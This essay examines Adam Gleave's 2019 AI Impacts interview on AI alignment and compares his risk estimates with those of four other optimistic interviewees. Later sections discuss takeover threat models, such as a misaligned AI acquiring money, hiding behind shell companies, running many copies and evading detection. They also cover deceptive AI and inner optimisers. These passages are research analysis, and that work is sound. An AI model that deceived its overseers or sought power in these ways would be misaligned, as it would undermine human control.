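# Adam Gleave's 2019 view that AI alignment is tractable

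## The interview and the series it belonged to

In a 2019 interview, AI safety researcher Adam Gleave explained why he was more optimistic about advanced AI than many others in his field, and why he still thought safety work was worth doing. He was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He finished his doctorate in 2022 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to his online biography, and now runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research institute he co-founded.

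Gleave's subject was alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its designers or users want, including in situations they did not foresee. Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future kind of system that would be about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Gleave thought, roughly, that alignment is tractable in the way other hard problems in machine learning are. But only some of the specific problems looked tractable to him, and he did not know whether anyone would ever need to solve the others.

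Asya Bergal and Robert Long interviewed Gleave on 27 August 2019 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The transcript, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), came out on 23 December. The interview was one of a series of five. According to AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* (2020), the group was exploring arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe by default, meaning that ordinary AI research and commercial pressure would make it safe without a separate safety movement. The other four interviewees were Rohin Shah, another Berkeley PhD student; Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI; and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. AI Impacts sought them out because they were relatively optimistic, so their agreement does not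 show what AI researchers in general believed.

The interviewers asked whether it is valuable for people to spend significant effort on work that purports to reduce the risk from advanced AI. (They asked Shah, who went first, about a stronger version that said "extremely high value".) They set ethical disagreements aside and asked about the facts. The question is slightly awkward for a series about optimism, because the value of the work doesn't depend only on the size of the danger. Christiano thought AI would probably turn out fine and that an extra person working on alignment could still make a real difference. Hanson agreed that AI would one day deserve a lot of effort but thought most of it would be wasted now. Gleave said yes, at the margin, because so few people were doing the work.

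### The pessimists and their vocabulary

The optimists compared their views with those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be disastrous. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) attributed the disagreement to MIRI researchers' expectations that human-level AI will probably arrive fast, perhaps in a sudden jump, and that developers who run into problems will have incentives to hack around them and redeploy. MIRI's researchers have not softened their view since, and in *The Problem* they predict an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

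Gleave summarized the MIRI view, admitting that his version might be a caricature. On this view, any AI not designed from mathematical principles is unsafe in ways its makers have not thought of. The failures appear only once the system is clever enough to do serious harm, and the system is actively trying to deceive people. Much of Gleave's case depends on how likely this hard version of the problem is.

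One speculative fear behind the hard version is the inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it on. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah explained the idea with a search for a program that plays tic-tac-toe well. At first the search finds rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square if it is free and blocking an opponent who has two in a row. Eventually it may find minimax, an algorithm that does its own searching by playing out every continuation to the end and picking the best move. Training a neural network is also a search, and Shah thought it would tend to find such programs because they solve hard tasks well. But the program's goal may not carry over to new situations even when its skill does. For example, evolution selected humans for reproducing, but once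 humans were clever enough, they began to pursue other goals.

The remaining term is takeoff, AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. People disagree over whether it will be gradual, with capability passing through intermediate stages, or discontinuous, with capability jumping past them. How long takeoff will last is a separate question, though the terms are easily confused. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Christiano instead proposed a comparison in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Likewise, an eight-year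 doubling should come before a two-year one.

A slow takeoff in this sense is still very fast. World output now grows at roughly 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. A slow takeoff does, however, provide warning. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for doublings that came without such warning and found two, both before 3000 BC, when records are sparse.

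Gleave remembered the ratio in this test correctly but got the lengths wrong. He defined a fast takeoff as output doubling in six months before it doubles in 24, and added that he was probably mangling the definition. The error matters a little. If the economy went straight from ordinary growth to doubling in a year, Christiano would count that as fast. It would not be fast by Gleave's version, because output would have doubled within 24 months before it doubled in six. The fast takeoff that Gleave called plausible, while leaning towards a slow one, was therefore more extreme than Christiano's definition requires. He meant very rapid exponential growth, and he still did not expect a jump.

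Yudkowsky thinks the test misses what he is afraid of. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he expected economic growth to stay ordinary until AI kills everyone. He argued that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and have hardly any of its effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of a human brain but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano's answer, in his essay, is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers will be improving usefulness all along. Yudkowsky did not accept that this makes smooth progress the default. The dispute matters for most of the series, because Shah and Hanson in particular rely heavily on progress being gradual.

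### The other four interviews

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis thought the pessimists were worried about the wrong thing. He accused Bostrom, Yudkowsky and to some extent Russell of supposing that a smart enough machine can do whatever it wants. He said that Neolithic villagers could still kill a genius from 2019 who was put in their village. He also thought it would not be hard to build a machine that people can switch off. He thought giving computers common sense was a very hard problem that would take decades. But he argued that no AI could come close to human intelligence without it, and that an AI with common sense would see that there is no point in turning the world into paperclips, the stock example of a badly chosen goal. He agreed that AI doing the wrong thing through incompetent design is a large problem, but said engineers already know to assume that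 things will fail and build in safety features. He thought the real danger was people deliberately using AI to do harm, which he saw as a political problem. He rated long-term AI safety a very low priority compared with cyber crime and the insecurity of internet-connected devices.

Davis made an exception to his point about off-switches for an AI that runs the power grid, since switching it off would be very disruptive. This exception is bigger than he made it sound, because more systems will be in that position as AI becomes more useful.

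Shah's argument rested mostly on gradual progress. If AI improves in steps, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail catastrophically, and he expected researchers to learn from the small failures and fix the underlying fault. He knew that others expect researchers to patch the symptom and redeploy, but he cited the large amount of research on fairness that followed once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. He also thought that any AI catastrophe would almost certainly involve deception, and he would be very surprised if no lesser deception had come to light first. Unfairness is a fairly mild precedent for deception, since it does not involve a system hiding anything.

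Shah also expected stronger systems to be more interpretable, meaning that people could more easily understand what goes on inside them, though he called this argument a lot sketchier. A narrow image classifier can get by on features that no person would use, such as, he joked, a detector for lemon tennis balls. A system that has to cope with a wide range of situations would do better with the features humans rely on, such as objects, causes and agents, and researchers could then look for those inside the network. Far more intelligent systems might move on to alien concepts, but he hoped that moderately superhuman ones would be helping with the problem by then. Shah offered this argument as an intuition, and it was not part of Gleave's case.

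In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano started from the idea that people will try to build AI that does what they want, and asked how good the arguments are that they will fail. He saw several ways disaster might be avoided, which he called saving throws, after the dice rolls that let players escape harm in role-playing games. There may be no real problem, or people may cope with it just by trying, or researchers may solve it on paper in advance. If none of these happens, people may decline to build systems that would destroy everything they value. He also thought that an unaligned AI might not be so bad, though he put little weight on this. He pointed out that the throws are not independent, because a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to bungle the decision not to build, though partial successes can still add up.

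Christiano and MIRI disagree partly about what alignment should cover. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what people want. MIRI's researchers have used the word for an AI that produces good outcomes when somebody runs it, and they also want guarantees about the AI systems it goes on to build. Christiano would leave that later problem to the next generation of systems, which will know more than we do. The rest of the disagreement is about the lack of progress so far. MIRI's researchers take it as a sign of some deep difficulty, but Christiano is not convinced, because he has seen too many technical problems that looked hopeless get solved after ten years of effort.

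Hanson objected mainly to the timing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people will know more about AI later and have more resources to spend on it, so anyone who wants the work done now needs a special reason. A sudden takeoff would be such a reason, because nobody would know when it was coming, but Hanson had been disputing that scenario with Yudkowsky for over a decade. He asked how "lumpy" innovation is. In every academic field, the most cited papers account for a small share of all citations, and the performance of the best locomotives has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He thought intelligence was likewise a large collection of modest tools, with no single discovery that delivers it.

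He also doubted that anyone can do much safety work without a concrete design. Engineers can walk through a particular nuclear plant and ask which pipe might burst, but he thought asking people now to deal with the problems of AGI was more like asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. He thought a dozen people, or perhaps a hundred, could keep watch. He worried that if thousands of enthusiasts raised the alarm too early, the public would ignore later warnings.

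In his Alignment Newsletter, Shah agreed with almost all of this but doubted that smooth progress in research leads to smooth progress in results. A few underlying abilities, such as learning from other people's culture, may support nearly every human task. Once machines have those abilities at about human level, they could start to outperform people at many tasks at once. Hanson's advice also depends heavily on AI being far off, and he thought it was at least a century away. MIRI's researchers now do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

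### What the optimists had in common

Bergal found that the optimism in the series often came from a belief that AGI will develop gradually and that people will fix problems as they find them. Shah, who summarised every interview except Davis's, found much the same. The four interviewees he covered were unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought discontinuities unlikely. They expected the problem to be easier to solve once there was more evidence about powerful systems, and they trusted the existing machine-learning community to try to solve it. Bergal wrote that all the interviewees seemed to expect no discontinuity, but Davis did not discuss the shape of takeoff, and his confidence had other sources.

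Bergal also noticed that the interviewees, though mostly technical researchers, often gave reasons that were not very technical. Whether developers will stop and repair a broken system is a question about institutions, and whether progress comes in small steps is partly a question about economic history. Bergal suggested that economists or sociologists might answer such questions better than safety researchers. That seems right, so technical credentials give both the optimists and MIRI less authority on these points than one might assume.

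Interviewees repeatedly complained, without prompting, that people who disagreed about AI risk did not engage with each other enough. Gleave was bothered that he did not know why others had reached different conclusions, and Hanson said that his criticisms had gone unanswered. Several of the optimists told the interviewers that they did not understand MIRI's view well, even though they rejected it.

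The five disagreed about the proposition itself. Davis gave the work very low priority and Hanson wanted most of it postponed, while Gleave sided with Shah and Christiano, who were both making careers of it. Gleave's clearest disagreement was with Hanson, over whether to build a research field early. Both expected far more people to take up the problem once it was close. Hanson concluded that building the field now is a waste, since a field is worth having only shortly before it is needed, whereas Gleave thought early researchers should lay foundations for those who come later. He was unsure, though, how much of their time field-building deserved, or whether it could change what other researchers choose to study.

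## The probabilities and whether they fit together

Gleave gave AI Impacts two sets of probabilities, one for how hard alignment will be and one for how dangerous advanced AI is. He put about 10% on the hard version of the problem, in which case he thought there was probably nothing anyone could do. He put 20–30% on people solving the problem by default unless they are completely careless. That left what he called a "big chunk" of probability for worlds where safety work might make a difference. He gave no figure for it, but AI Impacts reported it as 60–70%.

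Later in the interview, Bergal asked how likely it was that advanced AI would pose "a significant risk of harm" in a world with no separate safety movement. Gleave said 60–70%, assuming that people build advanced AI. He found it much harder to give a figure without that assumption, because other things might stop humanity from developing AI. Long then asked how far dedicated safety efforts could lower the 60–70% figure. In Gleave's median case, the safety community keeps growing at its 2019 pace and lowers it to 30–40%. His best case was 10–20%. He was very uncertain about these numbers, largely because he did not know how hard the technical problem is.

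"60–70%" refers to two different probabilities, the chance that safety work matters and the chance that AI is dangerous without it. The second probability also has to include cases where the problem is the hard version, so the danger can't be limited to cases where safety work could help.

### Checking the arithmetic

One way to check the two sets against each other is to multiply the risk in each kind of world by the probability of that world, then add the results. AI Impacts describes a similar method, adding up the probabilities of scenarios, as one way people estimate overall AI risk.

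Take the midpoints of Gleave's ranges: 10% for the hard version, 25% for solved by default and 65% for the worlds in the middle. Assume that harm is certain in the hard version and never happens where people solve the problem by default. If *m* is the risk in the middle worlds without a safety movement, then

0.10 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.65 × *m* = 0.65

and *m* is 0.55 ÷ 0.65, or about 85%. In the median case the overall risk is 35%, and the same sum gives 0.25 ÷ 0.65, or about 38%. The best case, at 15%, gives about 8%.

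The numbers can fit together. If nobody can do anything about the hard version, no amount of safety work gets the total below 10%, which is the bottom of Gleave's best-case range. This is consistent with his explanation that, in the hard version, developers would need a formally verified system, meaning one with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. He did not think they would manage that in time. The alternative was to stop everyone from building AI without such checks, which he saw as a very hard coordination problem.

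The overall risk also can't exceed 70–80% if 20–30% of the probability is on worlds where the problem is solved by default, and Gleave's 60–70% is close to that limit. At one end of his ranges (20% solved by default, 60% overall risk), the risk in the middle worlds is about 71%. At the other end (30% and 70%), it is 100%, which means that every world where the problem isn't solved by default ends in harm. The assumption that harm is certain in the hard version is probably too strong, but relaxing it makes little difference. If only four out of five of the hard worlds end in harm, the figure for the middle worlds rises from 85% to 88%.

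Going from 65% to 35% means that the safety movement's existence decides the outcome in about 30% of all futures, which is a surprisingly large role. Perhaps Gleave intended this, since he said that a few people working on safety could have extremely high leverage. But he also said it was hard to know whether one is changing the outcome at the margin, and 30 percentage points is a lot to expect from a field he considered very small.

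### What "a significant risk of harm" means

A risk of 65% is also hard to reconcile with Gleave's earlier statement that he was reasonably optimistic that "things will still work out okay" with no real safety community. Someone who expects disaster about two times in three would not normally be optimistic.

The problem may be that the question was ambiguous. "A significant risk of harm" could mean that harm happens, or only that a serious danger exists. Gleave asked Bergal whether she meant the chance that AI "does cause" such a risk, and she said yes. That did not settle the meaning, because both wordings, taken literally, are about whether a danger exists.

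If he meant that harm happens, the calculation stands, and the earlier remark contradicts it unless he had in mind a harm from which the world recovers. He may have, because nobody said how bad the harm had to be. An AI accident that killed thousands of people would be a significant harm, but things could still work out okay for humanity.

If he meant instead that a serious danger exists, the 85% is the share of middle worlds that contain one, and the chance of actual harm is lower, depending on how often people escape it. As an illustration, suppose "okay" means an 80% chance of avoiding harm (an invented figure, since Gleave gave none), which leaves a 20% chance of harm. The hard version accounts for 10 of those 20 percentage points. The other 10 are spread over the 55 points of dangerous middle worlds, so harm happens in about 18% of those worlds. On these numbers, AI would probably be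 dangerous and people would probably cope, which is a coherent view and sounds much more like the rest of the interview.

Christiano held a similar view. He told AI Impacts that the odds were maybe two to one, or about 67%, that a non-trivial alignment problem exists. But after allowing for ways the harm might be avoided, he expected alignment failures to reduce the future's value by only about 10%. If Gleave was talking about whether a danger exists, the two nearly agreed.

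Long's follow-up question, about how far safety efforts could reduce the probability, is some evidence that the number is a chance of harm, though safety work can also remove a danger. Gleave may also have been inconsistent, as people often are when they produce numbers on the spot. On balance, the danger reading seems more likely. In any case, it would be a mistake to quote him as giving a 60–70% chance of human extinction, because nobody asked him about extinction.

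### The other interviewees' figures

The other four interviews have the same problem, and it gets worse when their numbers are put side by side.

| Interviewee | Figure | What it measures | Safety effort assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave | 60–70% | Chance that advanced AI, if people build it, poses "a significant risk of harm" | No separate movement; 30–40% in the median case with one, 10–20% in the best case |
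| Shah | About 90% | Chance that AI does not cause human extinction by working against humans | No additional work by the safety movement |
| Christiano | About 10% | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI | About 5% with a concerted effort |
| Davis | Under 1% | Chance that autonomous AI is one of our major problems within 200 years | No safety institutes and no concern for regulation |
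| Hanson | None given | Asked the same question as Gleave | No separate movement |

People attached Shah's figure to different claims as they repeated it. In the AI Impacts interview, Bergal asked Shah for his credence that by default "things go well". He said 80 to 90%, then settled on 90% while complaining that it felt far too confident. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reported a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. The summary above the transcript uses the narrower wording about extinction. In the comments under Bergal's post, Wei Dai, who writes often about AI risk, objected that these are different claims. If 90% were right for all of them, there would be almost no chance of AI causing a disaster short of extinction. Shah chose the extinction wording as the best one and added that he might have said 80% or 95% at another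 time of day.

His number therefore leaves out deliberate misuse of AI and a future in which AI serves the values of only a few groups. In further comments on Bergal's post, he guessed that the work of longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-run future, would cut the risk from 10% to about 5%. He then added about five points to the first figure and four to the second because he was pessimistic about sudden takeoff, which made them roughly 15% and 9%. In the interview he had put the chance of doom after a sudden takeoff at 70%, so the five added points correspond to a 7 or 8% chance of a sudden takeoff.

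Christiano's 10% is a loss of expected value, not a probability of catastrophe. It could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. Since he thought that even an unaligned AI might not be so bad, he presumably put the chance of ending up with one above 10%. He was counting only failures of alignment in his own narrow sense. He called the number made up, and said it was below 50% but above 10% if AI comes soon.

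Christiano also had a general reason to start from a low probability, because few things can each reduce the future's value this much. A hundred independent losses of 10% each would leave less than one part in 30,000 of that value. Commenters on Shah's newsletter found this odd, because several dangers could each be enough to ruin the future, which would then be worth very little unless people dealt with all of them. The objection seems right against any claim that AI risk must be small, since Christiano's argument works only if the future is worth a lot to begin with.

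Davis's answers are the clearest example of how much the wording matters. When AI Impacts asked him nearly the same question it had asked Gleave, he called the chance that people will use AI destructively and cause serious harm "fairly large". His figure of under 1% covers only AI that becomes a major problem by itself. It also doesn't assume, as Gleave's does, that someone builds advanced AI, and Davis would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years. He and Gleave did disagree about autonomous AI, but comparing under 1% with 60–70% greatly exaggerates the gap.

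Hanson responded with a concern about false alarms. The closest thing to a risk figure in his interview with AI Impacts is an illustration about timing. If AI were two centuries away on average but could arrive all at once in any year, there would be a 1-in-200 chance of it arriving next year, and he agreed that would be high enough to justify doing something now. But he rejected the premise that AI would arrive suddenly.

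These figures can't be converted to a single scale. Turning Christiano's lost value into a chance of extinction would require knowing how good or bad he thought each kind of failure would be. Comparing Davis with Gleave would require Davis's probability that advanced AI arrives within 200 years, and Gleave's answer with misuse left out. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who had collected many such estimates, made the same complaint about most of them. People who give the same number may also still disagree. Shah said that his figure was far from that of the philosopher Will MacAskill, but that he probably agreed with MacAskill more than with a random safety researcher who also said 90%.

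The effect of safety work is a little easier to compare. In Gleave's median case, Christiano's estimate for a concerted effort and Shah's guess about longtermists, the work roughly halves each person's original risk estimate. This agreement is weak evidence, since Shah more or less assumed the halving and Christiano was imagining an effort that went very well. Still, it helps explain why all three could think the work worth doing despite such different risk estimates.

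### How people would build AGI

Gleave's other forecasts were about the route to AGI. He gave 10–20% to small variations on the techniques of 2019, meaning that researchers basically had the right algorithms already and needed a few tricks and more computing power. He gave 40–50% to anything that a typical researcher of 2019 could learn from a PhD thesis without too much work. This includes the 10–20%, which leaves about 30% for new algorithms that such a researcher could understand. He gave the remaining 50% or so to something radically different.

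The thesis test is looser than it sounds. Gleave thought that a researcher from the 1970s could have understood a thesis on deep learning, the dominant AI method in 2019, which trains neural networks with many layers. His 40–50% estimate even allowed for replacing gradient descent, the standard way of training such networks through many small corrections. It excluded only deep theoretical insights comparable to a new field of mathematics.

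He doubted the narrow route for two main reasons. The first was that systems in 2019 had poor memory, struggled to transfer what they learned between tasks or from simulation to the real world, and needed enormous numbers of examples. He could not see one simple trick fixing all of this, though he allowed that 10,000 times more computing power might help a lot. The second was an outside view, a judgement based on how similar cases usually turn out. AI had already gone through symbolic reasoning, expert systems and Bayesian methods, and he thought it would be surprising if the latest approach were the right one.

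Shah was more bullish, putting about 30% on small variations with vastly more computing power and data. In his interview, he had told AI Impacts there was a 30–40% chance of AGI within two decades by roughly current techniques, by which he meant anything assembled from ideas in the textbooks and conference papers of the time. If AGI came that way, he thought it was about 70% likely to be an inner optimiser. Gleave regarded inner optimisers as a speculative problem that nobody had yet shown to be real.

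Gleave thought that scaling up existing methods would probably fail, but that it was probably still the best option developers had, because no one can force the insight needed for a completely new way of doing AI.

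## The reasons for his optimism and the objections to them

Near the end of the interview, Long listed the reasons for optimism that Gleave had mentioned and asked how much each one contributed to his optimism. Gleave's answers are shares of his overall optimism, not estimates of how likely each claim was to be true. He warned that they might not add up to 100, and he left some weight for reasons he hadn't mentioned or thought of.

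| Reason | Gleave's weight in the transcript | Weight in AI Impacts' summary |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments for catastrophe are unconvincing | 40% | 40% |
| AI researchers will solve the problems in the course of their work | 20% | 20% |
| People will pay more attention as the problems come nearer | 15–20% | 20% |
| The hard version of the problem is unlikely | 10% | 10% |
| Better techniques will make the problems easier | 5% | 10% |

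AI Impacts raised the weight on better techniques from 5% to 10% in its summary, which helps bring the total to exactly 100%.

### The step from superintelligence to extinction

Gleave found the arguments for AI risk good enough to justify working on the problem, but not good enough to make him expect a disaster. He couldn't follow the step from a misaligned superintelligent AI to everyone's death. The AI would have to outwit all of humanity working against it, which is much harder than outwitting one person. Its opponents would know a lot about how it works, and it would start without property or legal protection. Davis makes a similar point with the genius among the Neolithic villagers.

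Gleave could imagine exceptions, such as people giving an AI a lot of power, or an AI becoming so capable that it could outsmart everyone. Killing everyone might also turn out to be easy, perhaps with a disease or nanotechnology. But then a clever and malevolent human could do it too, and he thought people should maybe be working on that danger as well.

He also relied on an outside view. When people describe a very big problem and have little concrete evidence for it, he tends to think they are wrong. AI Impacts' summary instead gives the outside view that most fears about technology were misplaced. Gleave mentioned this view but said he wasn't very compelled by it, because there are real reasons to think AI is different.

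Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supplied much of the step that Gleave found missing. He argued from six premises about the years to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
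4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause enormous damage.
5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The systems seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Gleave's argument is strongest when the AI starts from a weak position. An AI without property can still earn or steal money, rent computers or hide behind a shell company, and it can pay, persuade or threaten people into working for it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk that FAR.AI put online, Christiano describes the scenario he considers most likely. Before anything goes wrong, AI systems are already running factories and data centres, writing most code and doing much of the work of law enforcement. They are also the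 main check on other AI systems that misbehave. Gleave allowed for people giving an AI a lot of power, but he treated this as an exception. Christiano expects it to be the norm because handing over the work will be useful.

Humanity may not have the advantage of numbers either. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky therefore estimated that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal about 5–10% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earned money to buy more hardware. Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate against people and argues that they could win, but defers the question of why they would try.

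Gleave's point about inside knowledge stands up better to objections. Carlsmith expects people to have much better ways of detecting and containing bad AI behaviour by then, including other AI systems, and he thinks it far from certain that an AI seeking power would get it. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large laboratories are hard to hide. But knowing how a system was built is of limited use to people who can't tell what its goals are.

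Literal extinction may be harder still. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its national security work, argues that wiping out the species wouldn't be easy. This supports Gleave, who questioned whether humans would die. It weakens Carlsmith's argument much less, because that argument requires only a permanent loss of control and allows for an AI gaining power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services.

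The later arguments make a fairly strong case that hostile AI could win, which is where Gleave saw the gap, but a weaker case that AI would be hostile. Christiano himself said the striking claim is that misaligned systems may want to take over. Shah told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that developers could easily train a deceptive system by accident, as Carlsmith and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had argued. But he expected training to reward behaviour over a week or a month at most, so by default a system would learn to get whatever reward it could in that time rather than plan patiently to take over the world. Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and he told Robert Wiblin that he still knows of no particularly compelling argument that AI will end up with catastrophic goals by default.

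Carlsmith also can't supply the concrete evidence Gleave wanted. He made the reasoning more explicit, but it was still about systems nobody had built.

### Whether researchers will solve the problems

Gleave's next reason was that AI researchers would solve safety problems in the course of their ordinary work, because many valuable applications depend on solving them. His example was the reward function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour during training. Researchers were finding limits to what they could write as a formula, so they had turned more to imitation learning, in which a system learns from examples of people doing the task. Someone who can't get a robot to behave will look for a better imitation method even if they have never heard of AI safety. Gleave thought people like this were already doing the vast majority of safety research, and he found their work useful all the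 time. They were solving much narrower problems than the ones the safety community cares about, but he expected the problems to broaden as AI improved.

Everyone can see when a robot in the example gets the task wrong, but MIRI's researchers worry about failures that are harder to see. They also worry that developers will hack around faults and redeploy. Another of their objections would apply even to careful developers. According to Shah, MIRI expects the problem to be so hard that trial and error will produce only solutions that appear to work.

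In Carlsmith's example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it either not to lie or not to tell lies that they would detect. Christiano makes the same point about a system that gets a low score for disabling a server. The system could learn to leave servers alone, or it could learn to make sure that no human ever marks its behaviour down. He thinks it is very unclear which of these the training would produce, and both would look like a successful repair from the outside.

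Shah had pointed to the field's work on fairness. In a conversation under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he discussed the harder case of deception with DF, a fellow researcher. DF thought that people would notice deception early but wrongly believe they had fixed it. Shah replied that after a few failures people would at least know to expect it. DF said that this wouldn't help much if the AI was also getting smarter, and that a single person in charge of a big team could make the mistake. Shah pointed to the shareholders, governments and colleagues who constrain such a person, and to how cautious societies usually are, but he admitted that this wasn't enough to rule the scenario out.

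DF has the stronger argument here, because a developer who wrongly believes the fault is gone has no reason to be cautious.

### Whether people will pay attention in time

Gleave put another 15–20% on people paying more attention as the problems come nearer. Many researchers cared whether their systems caused harm but thought it was too early to work on this, since hundreds of times more people would naturally work on the problem later. Christiano had a similar view. Bergal (2019) reported him as saying that there wasn't yet good evidence for confident pessimism, so people who aren't worried now might still become worried later.

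Carlsmith mainly objects that attention to the risk may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet climate change is still getting worse. He expects something similar with AI, because some developers will think the risk is low or will accept it for profit, and their competitors will feel pressure to keep up. He grants that harm from AI could be quicker and easier to trace than harm from carbon emissions. He also notes that people have held back from human cloning and that the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

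Shah was less worried about competition. He thought racing was a bad trade for each side, because going a little faster gets a developer slightly more control over the future but also slightly raises the risk of extinction, which would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else. But he said he would worry more if AI risk was real and people still disagreed about it when powerful systems arrived. Carlsmith describes roughly this situation, and it seems quite likely, since people who think the risk is small will also be the most willing to race.

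The two reasons about people make up 35–40% of Gleave's case, about as much as his doubts about the arguments for catastrophe. This fits Bergal's observation that much of the optimists' reasoning is about institutions rather than technology. She suggested studying recent cases in which people in technology corrected faults in their software, especially when doing so went against their short-term profit. Gleave offered no such cases, and with imitation learning, fixing the problem was also profitable.

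### The hard version of the problem

Gleave gave 10% of the weight to the hard version being unlikely. He thought MIRI's viewpoint was productive for finding problems but probably didn't match the real world, and that many failures would show signs earlier, especially to people looking for them. This reason counts only for someone who already accepts the general case for AI risk, which may be why he gave it so little weight. He said that if the general case is right, this reason makes a big difference to how tractable the problems are.

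He expected early signs because he thought progress would be continuous. AI had advanced through many small tricks and a lot of computing power, and he saw no sign of a sudden insight that would change everything. He also thought a sudden jump in computing power was unlikely, because rich organisations were already spending billions of dollars on it, although cheap hardware could build up during a long slump in AI funding. A system can improve abruptly during training, but its developers will usually have trained others that are almost as capable. He found it a bit more plausible that many narrow systems would suddenly become much more useful once there were enough of them to do everything. But before that point, people could do most of the tasks that the systems could not.

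AI Impacts summarised Gleave's remarks by saying he believes discontinuous progress is "extremely unlikely", but he said only that he didn't see much reason for it and didn't expect it.

Early signs could be missing even if progress is smooth. Carlsmith points out that an AI needs some understanding of the world to see that power would be useful, and that it could use much the same understanding to predict which attempts to gain power people would catch. If it learns both at about the same time, the period of open misbehavior could be very short or absent. According to AI Impacts, Bergal raised a related worry with Shah: people might see a deceptive system fail and conclude that it had simply met an unfamiliar input. Shah thought it would be strange if nobody noticed and investigated a system that was hiding information, but said he had no particular argument that this couldn't happen.

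Christiano gives Gleave some support because he takes deception seriously but still expects clear experimental evidence before a catastrophe if the problem is real. The disagreement is about how long before the catastrophe that evidence would come, and gradual progress helps to lengthen that time.

Another problem with rejecting a caricature is that the real view may be milder and harder to dismiss. DF understood MIRI, or at least one of its researchers, to want a strong argument that an AI is safe, with proofs for some of the parts, that stands up to strict scrutiny. Developers could fail to meet that standard even in a world much less hostile than the one in the caricature Gleave rejected.

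### Better techniques

Gleave complained that many arguments for AI risk describe a problem that nobody knows how to solve, but do not account for the fact that nobody has to solve it yet. He expected people to have many new AI techniques by the time they did. He thought unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data, might help a lot by giving AI systems human concepts and making it easier for them to learn human values.

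Gleave said that when someone tells him we don't know how to model human preferences, he replies that we don't know how to do lots of things that humans can do. This reply is the best support for the idea that he considered alignment tractable like other hard problems in machine learning. He never said that all of alignment was tractable, but he thought that some safety problems might not be very hard and that many would prove less difficult in practice than they seem.

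He gave the idea only 5%, though he wondered whether he had already counted it among his doubts about the arguments for catastrophe. He also said it doesn't answer the argument that AI may become good at achieving goals faster than people become good at specifying them, and that general progress in AI won't necessarily close that gap.

An AI can also understand what people want without wanting it itself. Carlsmith expects sophisticated systems to know what behaviour their testers are looking for, whether or not they share the testers' aims. Having human concepts would make an AI more helpful if it meant well, but it would also make a deceptive AI more convincing. This kind of progress therefore helps only if developers can also shape what the system is trying to do.

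### Why he thought safety work was worth doing

Gleave's case for safety work began with the fact that AI researchers were trying to build AGI. He saw no obstacle that would stop them forever, and he believed success would transform the world. He thought this alone was a good reason for some people to pay attention.

He also worried about robustness, a system's ability to keep working on unusual inputs or against an opponent trying to make it fail. Researchers had become good at building superhuman systems for narrow tasks with precise goals. His examples were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. He said that all of them lacked robustness and that some systems of this type failed in surprising ways, much as an image classifier can misread a slightly altered picture. The field wasn't paying much attention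 to the problem, and seemed to him almost obsessed with flashy results at the expense of rigorous engineering. Even aeronautical engineers, whose safety standards are very high, have accidents with their first systems.

There were also technical gaps. An AI can't work out from first principles what humans want, and nobody had a good way to give it that information. Nobody had ruled out inner optimisers either. Gleave thought that a few people working on such problems could have very large effects, especially if they persuaded other researchers to work on them too.

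Gleave described a field that neglected reliability, yet he based more than a third of his optimism on trust in its researchers. He explained this tension mostly by timing, since he expected researchers to act once the problems were obvious or they faced strong commercial or outside pressure, but not as early as he would like. He said that self-driving cars had a reasonably good safety record, but that their risks are very obvious.

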